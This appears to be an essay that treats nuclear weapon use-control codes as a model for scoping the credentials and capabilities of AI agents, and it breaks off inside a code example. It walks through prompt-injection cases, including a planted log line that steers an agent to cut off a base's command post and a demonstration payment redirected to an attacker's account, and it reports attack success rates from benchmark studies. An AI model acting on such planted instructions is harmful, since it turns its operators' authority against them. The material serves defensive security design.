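# Capabilities and scoped credentials for AI agents as software counterparts of nuclear use-control codes

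## What a nuclear use-control code does, and what its software counterpart must do

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon until someone enters the right code, so a person can have the weapon without having the power to use it. The United States began to fit these locks in the early 1960s as part of a wider practice called use control, which covers the devices and procedures that ensure timely authorized use of a nuclear weapon while preventing or delaying an unauthorized detonation.

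Software engineers want the same separation for AI agents, meaning AI models that act by calling tools such as programs, databases and network services. An agent usually works under a login and can do whatever that login permits, at any time and for any reason. A software counterpart of the weapon code would let the agent reach a system but act there only on an authorized task. The weapon code is a useful model partly because it has a sixty-year history, including some embarrassing episodes.

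### Why the weapons got locks

Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* traces the policy that only the president may order nuclear use to 1948. The Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. The early bombs had no locks, so anyone who possessed one could detonate it. President Truman kept them in civilian custody because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use one.

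That arrangement could not continue under NATO's plans for Europe, which put American weapons on allied aircraft. In late 1960 the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew toured NATO bases with members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The party was appalled, according to *Harold M. Agnew* (Garwin, 2015). In Germany, fighters flown by German pilots stood on quick-reaction alert with US warheads. One American soldier with an automatic rifle stood at the end of the runway, with orders to shoot if a loaded plane tried to take off. Agnew advised a soldier in West Germany to shoot at the bombs instead, according to the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (2014). The United States formally controlled those weapons, but in practice the pilot did unless the sentry could stop him in time.

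Agnew and Donald Cotter of the Sandia weapons laboratory proposed a coded device. Many officers disliked it because they resented the idea that the military needed a lock and feared that the lock would fail when they needed the weapon. Changing the name from "preventive" to "permissive" action link helped overcome their objections. The discovery that a commander could spread locked weapons more widely and closer to the front also helped, because an enemy who captured one could not easily use it.

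President Kennedy signed the White House order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, on 6 June 1962. It covered all weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The order came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* presents it as a response to the crisis. Garwin, who helped push the program through the White House, recalls that the staff only later calculated the cost, which was $20,000 for each of 7,000 weapons, or $140 million.

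Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, attached a memorandum listing four things such a lock might do, in rising order of difficulty. It might stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political requirement of US control, prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis or battle, or make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought the available hardware would work well against a deranged individual and deter unauthorized use by troops. Protection against seizure had to wait for a mechanism that would destroy the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock.

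### Two opposite failures

The current American definition of use control dates from 5 August 2026, when the Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) replaced a 2024 order. The definition covers any equipment or procedure that secures the "timely authorized use" of a nuclear explosive while "precluding or delaying" an unauthorized detonation. The word "delaying" allows for measures that only give people time to recapture a stolen weapon.

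The department also defines the two kinds of failure. Deliberate unauthorized use is a detonation that the national command authorities did not authorize, or the theft of a nuclear explosive, when either results from a deliberate malevolent act. Theft counts even if the thief never gets the weapon to work. Denial of authorized use is any unauthorized act that would prevent the weapon's authorized use or intended functioning.

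A nuclear weapon must always work on a proper order and never otherwise. Designers call the tension between these requirements "always/never", which is also the title of a Sandia National Laboratories documentary. A measure that serves one requirement can easily undermine the other. For example, welding the arming circuit open would prevent unauthorized use but leave the country with no deterrent. The Department of Energy requires its staff to check whether each control harms other goals and to document the tradeoffs.

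### What the public record shows about PALs

In 1962, most weapons were to get an electro-mechanical lock that needed a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take one got a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, and the plugs went into safes that could destroy their contents. People could get around the early locks, though with difficulty, according to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), slides by the computer security researcher Steven Bellovin. Some locks carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. Later designers put the lock deep inside the weapon and added a tamper-resistant skin. Bellovin infers that the lock interrupts something every weapon of its class needs to explode, probably the high-voltage supply to the detonators. He advises computer security people to find the "One True Mandatory Path"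 and block it.

The code is kept apart from the weapon. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the numbers, and that in an emergency a headquarters could release them to the American custodian in the field, which would return the weapon to its earlier readiness. How much separation a PAL provides therefore depends on who currently has the code. In Garwin's account of the early procedure, the pilot entered a four-digit code, later a six-digit one, on the way to the target. The card that the president carries holds different numbers, which authenticate the order to use nuclear weapons. According to Bellovin, the PAL codes themselves are stored encrypted at air bases.

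One lock accepts several codes. Some arm different groups of weapons, and others disarm, test or rekey the lock. Designers gave groups of weapons different codes partly because a technician who opened a weapon to replace its power supply might learn its code. Also, by the 1960s and 1970s, a president might want to release only some weapons, such as the nuclear artillery in Germany. Headquarters must therefore be able to derive the code for one device from a master code without letting a technician work out the master code from the device. Crews can also change codes in the field to recover from a false alarm or from a crisis in which commanders released codes and then stood down.

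Entering too many wrong codes locks the weapon permanently, and it must be returned for remanufacture. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes two further features. Command disablement lets the holder of a weapon deliberately wreck its critical components, and active protection systems may do the same automatically when they detect tampering.

Entering the correct PAL code does not by itself fire a weapon. American practice requires three conditions, which *Nuclear Command and Control* lists as authorization, environment and intent. The president or a lawful successor must have authorized the use. The weapon must sense the conditions of a real delivery, such as the free fall of a bomb. The officer in command must give an unambiguous signal. The Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in silos, similarly separates enabling from launch. An officer quoted by Air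 Force Global Strike Command said enabling the missile is "like cocking that gun". Once it is enabled, the two crew members must cast launch votes.

The inner workings of modern PALs are secret. After library research and requests under the Freedom of Information Act, Bellovin wrote that he knew nothing definite about them. The stated design goal is that a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not cause a detonation without the code. Outsiders cannot check whether the newest PALs meet that goal.

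The effect of the try limit, at least, is easy to calculate. The actual limit is not public, so assume ten. A six-digit code has 1,000,000 possible values, and a thief who guesses ten different ones has a chance of

10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 100,000.

With no limit, and five seconds for each guess, the same thief could try every value in about 58 days. A four-digit code would take under 14 hours. Up to a point, the limit protects the weapon more than the extra digits do. It is weaker when weapons share a group code, because a thief who takes ten of them and tries ten new guesses on each improves the odds to 1 in 10,000. The calculation assumes that somebody picked the code at random.

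People sometimes claim similar odds for human checks, with less justification, because multiplying the odds works only when the checks are independent. If one inspector misses a fault one time in ten, five independent inspectors in a row should all miss it one time in 100,000. But people who know that someone else will look tend to look less carefully. In 2007 a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six live nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Five separate checks should have caught the error, but the staff had replaced the official procedure with their own informal checklist and did not carry out any of the five properly.

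### Where the locks fell short

Deployment was slow. Wiesner's memorandum gave August 1964 as the completion date for the full NATO program, and in March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the project the highest national priority. But according to Bellovin's history, weapons in Greece or Turkey were still unprotected in 1974, when the two NATO members were in open conflict. In 1981 half of the PALs were still mechanical combination locks.

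Kennedy's order covered bombs for carrier aircraft in European waters, but Navy weapons at sea went without working PALs. The Navy's reasons were that foreigners had no custody of its weapons, capture at sea was unlikely, and a submarine might not be able to receive a code. Some radio signals to a submerged submarine carry only about one bit a minute. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required much of the crew to cooperate, and added a use-control system to its submarine missiles only by 1997.

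The best-known story about the Minuteman's unlock code remains in dispute. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off a decision on locks for these missiles until a feasibility report was ready. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, alleged in 2004 that the Air Force had then set the code to eight zeros and left it there until 1977, because it worried more about delay than about an unauthorized launch. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the military, when asked by the House Armed Services Committee, said such a code "has never been used to enable" Minuteman.

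Blair (2015) uses the Air Force's own papers to show how control of the enable code changed. In a technical manual in force in 1973, the normal setting for the eight code dials in the launch center is 00000000, and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. The crew enabled the missile by turning a switch. A manual from March 1978 adds a step in which a crew member enters an unlock code. According to the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, the command made the change because it wanted to let one of the two officers sleep on duty. To make that safe, it had to end the launch center's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the room. From then on, the code arrived only with a launch order.

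The documents support Blair on what matters for use control, though they leave the Air Force a literal defense. The 1973 manual refers to a "secure code" that the switch makes available to the next panel, so perhaps the real code was inside the equipment and the zeros were just the dials' resting position. *Nuclear Command and Control* notes another defense, that the zeros were only the use-control code. On any of these readings, two officers underground could enable the missile without getting a code from anyone outside.

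### From the weapon to the AI agent

An AI model by itself only produces text. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, passes text to it and carries out the tool calls it writes. When a call has to reach a protected system, the harness presents a credential, which is data that shows the system who is asking or what they may do. Passwords and tokens are both credentials. A server issues a token, usually with an expiry time and a limited purpose. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. The scope of a credential is the set of actions and resources it covers. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it in a stated way.

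Prompt injection makes these controls urgent. An attacker places text in a web page, email or log file that an agent will read, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. The model receives its operator's request and the planted text in the same stream and may act on either.

Wiesner's list fits this situation fairly well. An agent influenced by planted text resembles the troops in a crisis, who hold the weapon legitimately and might use it without orders. A stolen token resembles the seized weapon. Once a bomber crew has the code, the PAL no longer restrains the crew. Similarly, once an agent has a credential, planted text can lead it to do anything the credential covers.

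In a hypothetical example, a military base runs a network of 2,000 machines. At 02:00 its monitoring software flags server 417, which holds supply records, as infected, and the security staff estimate they have 30 minutes before the infection spreads. An AI agent reads the alerts and logs. A service called the network controller can read the status of any machine, isolate it, reconnect it or change its settings. The duty officer wants the agent to use the controller only to isolate server 417.

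Suppose the agent has an administrator's password for the controller. The password covers 2,000 × 4 = 8,000 combinations of machine and action, but the job needs only two: reading the status of server 417 and isolating it. The intruder has left a line in the server's log claiming that the infection comes from the machines in the base command post. If the agent acts on that line, it cuts off the command post, which is the counterpart of unauthorized use. If the intruder instead floods the service that issues tokens, so that the agent's token doesn't arrive until 02:31, the result is a denial of authorized use. A delay caused only by a duty officer who is slow to approve would not meet the Department of Energy's definition of denial, which requires an unauthorized act, but it would still fail the "timely" requirement in the department's definition of use control.

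Each PAL feature, together with the "timely" in the definition, turns into a requirement for the software:

1. Every request to the protected system must pass a check that the agent has no way around. A PAL sits inside the weapon, on a path that any detonation needs. On the base, the check belongs at the network controller. An instruction to the agent to isolate only server 417 is more like the sentry on the runway.

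2. The authority to act must stay away from the agent until a task needs it. The Minuteman crews before 1977 show what happens otherwise: a code stored next to the switch protects very little. An agent that starts every shift with the controller password in its settings file is in the same position.

3. A credential must cover named actions on named machines. Group codes let a president release the artillery in Germany and nothing else. The agent's token should cover two combinations out of the 8,000, so that the planted line about the command post leads only to a refusal.

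4. Whoever issues credentials must be able to change and cancel them, and a forgotten one should expire without anyone's help. PAL crews can rekey a weapon after a false alarm. The agent's token should stop working when server 417 is isolated, or at 02:30 if the job fails.

5. Wrong requests must run out. Guessing is hardly the danger in software, since a program can present a random token of 128 bits, equivalent to about 39 decimal digits, where soldiers under battlefield conditions could not cope with more than twelve. Repeated requests outside the token's scope are a better warning sign. An agent that asks three times to isolate the command post should lose its access, and a person should find out why.

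6. Tampering or theft must spoil the credential. A PAL-equipped weapon can wreck itself when someone breaks into it. Software is at a disadvantage here, because a thief can copy a token perfectly and leave the original in place, with no seal to break. The controller therefore has to notice the theft at the moment of use, for example by refusing a token that comes from the wrong machine.

7. An authorized request must get through in time, even when parts of the network are failing. For the base that means approval, issue, check and isolation inside 30 minutes, with an intruder present who would like to prevent it.

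Requirements 5 and 7 conflict, as locks and readiness did for the generals of 1962. An intruder who can send bad requests in the agent's name can trip the lockout on purpose and keep server 417 connected past the deadline. Allowing more bad requests before the lockout makes this harder, but it also gives a misled agent more chances. The right limit depends on which mistake would harm the base more. The base might tolerate a few bad requests to isolate a supply server, and a quick call to the duty officer for a fresh token, but it probably should not tolerate any to disconnect the command post.

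## Placing the check at the protected resource

The agent on the base may act on the line that the intruder planted in server 417's log. The check on its requests therefore has to remain effective even while the agent is unknowingly working for the intruder. Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed, when the threat was a person with a valid login who wrote hostile programs.

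### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972) reported for a panel of experts in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that no commercial system could safely allow this if users could write their own programs. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

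The panel set three conditions for the monitor. It must be tamperproof. Every access attempt must go through it, and any program that bypasses it counts as part of the security machinery and must meet the same conditions. It must also be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, because otherwise they can't know that it works.

Anderson checked a Honeywell machine, the HIS 635, against the conditions. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and the operating system ran mostly with the memory check switched off. The operating system couldn't serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze and testers had already broken into it several times.

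Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned such experience into design principles. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They also explained why the mechanism should be small. Normal users don't try improper paths, so a flaw that opens one never shows up in normal use, and someone has to find it by reading the code. Their protected subsystem is a bundle of programs and data in which only those programs can touch the data, and outsiders can call the programs only at fixed entry points.

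PAL designers reached a similar solution when they took a lock that a thief could wire around and buried it inside the weapon. The crew still entered the code from outside, but a thief had to take the weapon apart to bypass the lock. One designer thought that bypassing a PAL should be about as hard as taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Burying the lock helps meet the "every attempt" condition, and the protective skin helps meet the tamperproof one. Only people with access to the secret designs can judge whether they meet the third.

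The decision belongs with the resource because an AI model fails all three conditions when it has to enforce its own limits. Planted text can change its behavior, programs it starts don't consult it, and nobody can completely analyze a network with billions of parameters.

### Five places to put the check

The easiest check to add is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "isolate only server 417." It helps with honest mistakes, but Silverlock argues in *The Agent Access Model*, on the blog of the network security vendor Cloudflare, that a limit you can talk your way past is not a boundary. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a typical failure in which the agent finishes the visible task while silently breaking the policy, and the tool carries out the offending call as normal. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a sandboxed test of 27 models in which planted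 text presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time and 15 flagship models 18.9% of the time. One flagship never did, so the choice of model matters a great deal, but an operator can't tell in advance which planted text will succeed against a given model.

The harness is a better place for the check because ordinary code there receives each tool call, with its arguments, before the call runs. The harness in *Agentao* (2026), for example, allows the call, denies it or asks the user. Many harnesses do much less by default. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which are toolkits for building agents. All three limit which tools an agent gets, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorized, so the model's output determines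 where the money goes. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's normal path changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic's own gate, ScopeGate, refused the identical call because the attacker's account was not on the operator's list of allowed accounts.

Even a careful harness checks only the calls that pass through it. According to *ActPlane* (2026), it misses what happens once a tool starts running, such as the tool launching a second program. General-purpose tools make this worse. *Tether* (2026) describes a rule against uploading a file that was copied from a sensitive one and not rewritten since. A monitor can apply this rule directly to tools that only write or copy files, but with a general command-line tool it gets only a string of text for each command and has to approximate the rule.

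A tool gateway is a separate program between the agent and its tools, so a fault in the harness doesn't disable it. One gateway can serve many agents, but it covers only the traffic that reaches it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers its checker as either a proxy or a library. The proxy needs no change to the agent's code but misses tools built into the agent, while the library covers those tools but needs a few lines of new code. Missing the built-in tools matters less if they have neither a credential for the resource nor a route to it.

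The service that owns the resource is the closest match to the buried PAL, because requests from a tool, a script or a thief's laptop all arrive there. But its only information about the task comes from the credential, so it can enforce only the task restrictions that the credential includes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this permission correctly, then issues a credential that permits sending mail without restricting the message or recipient. The mail service correctly accepts the credential as valid and would deliver any message to anyone.

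The operating system and the network can block actions the harness misses, such as a stray script reading a file or opening a connection. But they work with files, processes and addresses, while a policy is written in terms of tasks and recipients. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this mismatch a semantic gap. A firewall can block a destination, but it usually can't distinguish a harmless request from a disastrous one to the same encrypted service. Silverlock recommends using harness and network checks together and building them so that if one fails, the other still works.

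The table shows how each check, used alone, would handle two events on the base. In the first, the agent uses its ordinary controller tool to try to isolate the command post. In the second, a script that the agent started uses the agent's credential to send the same request directly to the controller. The controller's row assumes the controller can limit a credential to particular machines. The other rows assume the credential is an administrator's password.

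| Place of the check | Request through the tool | Request from a script |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Stops it only if the model complies | Misses it |
| Harness | Stops it | Misses it |
| Tool gateway | Stops it | Misses it, unless only the gateway can reach the controller |
| Network controller | Stops it | Stops it |
| Operating system or network | Misses it | Stops it if the rules block the script's route |

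### Where the base should put it

The network controller should check each request itself if it can. A lot of equipment can't, because it recognizes only an administrator who may do everything. The staff can then put a gateway in front of the controller, give the administrator's password only to the gateway, and set the firewall so that only the gateway can connect to the controller. The gateway then allows only the two combinations of machine and action that the job needs.

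This arrangement meets the "every attempt" condition only if someone identifies every way around the check. The controller may have a web console, a maintenance login and a backup account. The agent might also be able to log in to the network switches and cut off the command post without involving the controller. Any of these would bypass the check.

The gateway should offer the agent two narrow tools, one to read a machine's status and one to isolate it, because a tool that ran any controller command would force the gateway to interpret arbitrary text. If the intruder can edit the inventory so that the name "server 417" points to a machine in the command post, the gateway will approve a request that looks correct but acts on the wrong machine. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that identifies the actual target before deciding and then confirms that the operation reaches that target.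 On the base, the gateway could use the controller's own permanent identifier for each machine, which the agent cannot change.

Even a gateway this simple can contain a serious mistake. An early ScopeGate prototype checked payment amounts against a ceiling, but its own tests showed that "not a number", the value computers use for undefined results, got past the check. Mellafe Zuvic fixed this by requiring a finite number within the permitted range. The repaired version refused all 48 hand-built attacks and all 29 unauthorized calls from an AI attacker that had 40 attempts and received the reason for each refusal. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that these results cover one attacker with a small budget.

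### AgentCap: a token for each call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, built a fuller version of the gateway and tested it on standard benchmarks. Their system works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A wrapper takes each tool call the agent proposes, along with a declared purpose, and a policy engine decides whether to issue a token for that call. A gateway checks the token immediately before passing the call to the tool server.

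The engine issues a token only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The agent is not in quarantine for earlier misbehavior.
2. The policy lists the tool.
3. Sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, have support from a trusted source.
4. The declared purpose is one that the policy permits for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens for any required earlier steps.
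7. The new token would not create a forbidden combination with tokens the agent holds, such as reading private data and sending messages outside.

The signed token specifies the agent, session, action, resource and purpose, along with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. The gateway can verify the signature without contacting the engine, but it needs current records to check whether the token has been cancelled or used up. In the sample policy for a bank, a payment token lasts 30 seconds, works once, and requires the agent to have already obtained permission to look up the balance. An agent may pass a token to another agent only with the same or tighter limits.

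The third condition is the main defense against planted text. If a transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker, the fourth condition doesn't block the payment, because "pay a bill" is a permitted purpose and the model chooses which purpose to declare. The engine still refuses, since the attacker's account appears only in untrusted text. If the user had named the same account in the request, the payment would go through. On the base, the duty officer's order would support "417" as a target, but the command post would appear only in the log.

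AgentCap's trust score is the counterpart of the PAL's limit on wrong codes. It starts at 0.8 and drops by 30% after each refusal or other anomaly, so it falls to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. With the default settings, an agent loses its authority to make changes after the second anomaly and goes into quarantine after the third. A normal outcome raises the score by only 1% of its distance from 1.

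These numbers create the problem that the base had with its lockout. The sample payment rule requires a score of at least 0.8, so by the published formulas a single refusal puts payments out of reach. Recovering from 0.56 then takes 79 normal outcomes, because

1 − 0.44 × 0.99⁷⁹ ≈ 0.801.

An intruder who can provoke one bad request could therefore stop legitimate payments for quite a while. The checks themselves add negligible delay, with median times of about 67 microseconds to issue a token and 80 to verify one.

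Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 with and without AgentCap on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and 949 cases in which planted text is meant to divert the agent. InjecAgent has 1,054 attack cases, to which they added 51 clean ones. Each pair in the table gives the result without AgentCap first, then with it.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | Drop in clean tasks completed |
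|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

On AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o fell from about 430 to about 50, far too large a change to be luck. The performance loss on clean tasks is less certain, because the drops of 3.1 and 5.9 points each amount to three tasks, out of 97 and 51 respectively. Each figure comes from a single run, and GPT-5.4's answers varied randomly, so a repeat could easily move these numbers by a task or two. On InjecAgent, the performance loss under attack is clearer, at 12 points for GPT-4o and almost 8 for GPT-5.4.

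Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o aimed only to make the agent write something false or harmful in its reply, which involves no tool call and so never reaches the gateway. The others exploited gaps in the policy, either by using an argument it didn't treat as sensitive or by getting a sensitive value in through a field it had failed to mark as untrusted. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, apparently under the same policy, so the stronger model probably contributed to that result along with AgentCap.

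Each AgentDojo policy was written by hand from the tool descriptions and user tasks, then frozen before the test. This reasonably approximates an organization that knows its agent's jobs well. It is weaker evidence about an agent with open-ended work or an attacker who has studied the policy. The threat model also assumes that the attacker can't bypass the wrapper and gateway, so whoever installs the system has to find every route to the protected resource.

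### Progent and AC4A

Progent is meant to save people the work of writing policies. A language model reads the user's request and drafts rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes. A solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, determines whether each change would allow anything new. Changes that only tighten the rules take effect at once, while any that loosen them need approval.

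Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. To complete the list, the agent must send a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes allowing more tools, which requires approval. The agent then learns the user's Slack name, and Progent automatically limits messages to that name. One of the emails contains a planted request to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model into proposing an email-sending tool, the solver flags the change, and the approver can refuse it.

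In the Progent paper's tests on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without the system and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, another set of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These figures come from the least careful setting, in which the system automatically approved every change that loosened the rules. When people reviewed those changes, the AgentDojo rate fell to zero. Only 6% of all changes loosened the rules, so reviewing them should take little time.

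Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent on their own AgentDojo cases. With GPT-4o it completed 68.04% of clean tasks and 59.64% of attacked ones, compared with AgentCap's 78.35% and 74.88%, and it let more attacks through. Progent's generated rules often blocked legitimate calls with arguments the model hadn't predicted. The comparison favors AgentCap somewhat, since its makers ran the test and had written policies by hand for each domain. For a recurring job such as isolating a flagged server, writing the policy by hand once seems worth the effort. Progent makes more sense when nobody knows in advance what the user will ask.

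*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives a larger role to the application that owns the resource. The application arranges its resources in a tree, such as year, month and day for a calendar, and supplies a function that works out which permissions a call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those the call needs, and allows the call only if none remain. On the base, a request to isolate server 417 needs the "isolate" permission for that machine. If the agent has only "read status", "isolate" remains, and the call fails. For agents that use a web browser, AC4A hides the parts of a page the agent has no permission to see.

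AC4A relies on the application's function to report correctly what each call accesses. If a calendar reports that a call reads January when it actually reads to the middle of February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit and cannot detect the error. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the system on a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking, but they don't measure how well it resists attacks. They also include a mode called YOLO, in which a language model grants whatever permission the agent lacks. They state that this mode is not secure.

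### Can a gateway tell whether a call is wise?

A gateway can verify that the agent is allowed to isolate server 417, but not that isolating it is a good idea. If the intruder forged the 02:00 alert to make the base cut off its own supply records, the request would still pass every check. Sharma and Grossman concede that access control can keep an agent within its permissions but can't make it take the correct action. A PAL has the same limit, since it accepts the right code whether or not the order behind it is sensible.

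I think the objection is correct, but we can't expect the gateway to make this judgment. The person who writes or approves the permission has to make it earlier, and should ask what would happen if the agent used the permission at the worst possible moment. Wrongly isolating a supply server is a nuisance that staff can reverse once they discover the forgery, but wrongly isolating the command post during an intrusion could be a disaster. The agent shouldn't have that second permission at all, even if it is usually sensible.

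Rules can also capture some of what a careful person would check. For example, the gateway could require a fresh status reading before it isolates anything. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) goes further with a monitor that tracks messages, tool results and where data came from, because a single call often doesn't contain enough information to decide whether to allow it. But more rules bring more mistakes. *NOMOS* warns that an enforcement layer without judgment will carry out a defective policy exactly as written, and its system tests the rules for defects before using them.

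A second AI model could also review each permitted call. This is reasonable as long as the reviewer can only hold or refuse a call. An intruder who fools both models can then still reach only server 417. The reviewer could wrongly block a genuine isolation at 02:29, so the duty officer needs a quick way to overrule it.

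## Giving an agent an object capability instead of an identity

The gateway on the base can refuse a bad request only if it has a record of who may do what. Engineers can keep that record with the machines or with the program that uses them. The choice affects how much harm the planted line in server 417's log can do.

### Two ways to store the same permissions

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described permissions as a matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. A corner of the base's matrix might look like this:

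| | Server 417 | Server 418 | Command post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty officer | read status, isolate, reconnect | read status, isolate, reconnect | read status, isolate, reconnect |
| AI agent | read status, isolate | | |
| Backup program | read status | read status | |

Most cells of a full matrix are empty, so systems store it by column or by row. Storing it by column gives each machine an access control list of everyone who may use it. Server 417's list has three names. Storing it by row gives each program a list of what it may use. The agent's row has one entry, "server 417: read status, isolate", which is a capability if the agent cannot forge or alter it.

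Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, dispute the conclusion of many computer scientists that the two arrangements are equivalent. They argue that the matrix is a snapshot that leaves out the rules for changing it. Lampson's paper did include such rules, including one that requires a flag for a program to pass an access on, but most people remember only the matrix.

An access control list has to name its users, so someone must register every program that might act and remove it afterward. To avoid this, systems in practice register people's accounts and let programs run under them. An agent that the duty officer starts then gets all of the officer's permissions, including access to the command post. Capabilities don't require this registration, because whoever starts the agent gives it the permissions it needs. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound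 identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, prefer capabilities partly for this reason, since they expect agents to be numerous and short-lived.

Access control lists are better for audits. An inspector who wants to know who can isolate the command post reads one list. With capabilities, the inspector would have to search every program on the base.

### Hardy's compiler

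Dennis and Van Horn described capabilities in 1966, when several people's programs had begun to share one machine. In their design, a supervisor program keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a stretch of memory, and specifies the permitted actions, such as reading or executing. The computation gives the supervisor an entry's position in the list, and the supervisor looks up the entry, so the computation never touches it directly.

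The best-known argument for working this way came two decades later from an engineer named Norm Hardy. The story that Hardy tells in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) took place around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers:

1. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, and could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output.
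2. Tymshare wanted statistics on how people used the language. Its engineers had the compiler write them to a file called STAT in the directory SYSX, and gave the compiler a license to write any file there.
3. The same directory held BILL, the company's billing records.
4. A customer who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the debugging file.
5. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to BILL. It could, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

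The compiler had permission to write to BILL but no reason to, while the customer had no permission. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it served two masters, had authority from each, and could not indicate which authority it was using.

None of the obvious fixes worked. The compiler couldn't block writes to every file in SYSX, because some people had a legitimate reason to write there. Blocking only BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its own authority and its customer's, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

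In a capability system, the compiler would start with a capability for STAT, and the customer would pass it another for the debugging file. The compiler would have no file names to look up, and a customer without a capability for BILL could not pass one to the compiler.

An AI agent with an administrator's password is the same kind of deputy. It uses the duty officer's authority to act on the name "command post", which comes from the intruder's log line. The payment agent in Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration similarly used its operator's authority to pay an account the attacker supplied. Connecting an agent to more tools makes this worse. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security company's blog post, points out that an agent connected to file, database, email and command-line servers has the permissions of all four at once, so text in an email can trigger a command.

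### What a program can reach

In an object-capability system, the capabilities are ordinary references between the parts of a program, called objects. Each object has private data and a few operations that other objects can call if they have a reference to it. An object can have a reference only if its creator supplied it at the start, if it created the referenced object itself, or if another object passed it the reference in a message.

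In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro sum up the result as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If Alice, Bob and Carol are objects, Alice can give Bob a reference to Carol only if she already has references to both. Two groups of objects with no connection between them stay unconnected, because no object has references to both groups.

This fails if there is another way to get or share a reference. C++ programs can turn a number into a reference and so reach an object nobody gave them. Java and Smalltalk have global variables through which two objects can communicate without holding references to each other.

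Miller and Shapiro show the practical difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two file names to cp, which therefore needs access to every file its user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files first and passes cat two open connections. Those connections are all the access cat needs, although Unix also gives it the rest of the user's access.

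### A wrapper and a forwarder for server 417

On the base, the gateway has a reference to an object called `controller`, which can do anything to any machine. The agent should get something much weaker, so the gateway builds a wrapper:

```
make_isolator(controller, machine_id):
    return object:
        status():   return controller.status(machine_id)
        isolate():  return controller.isolate(machine_id)
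```

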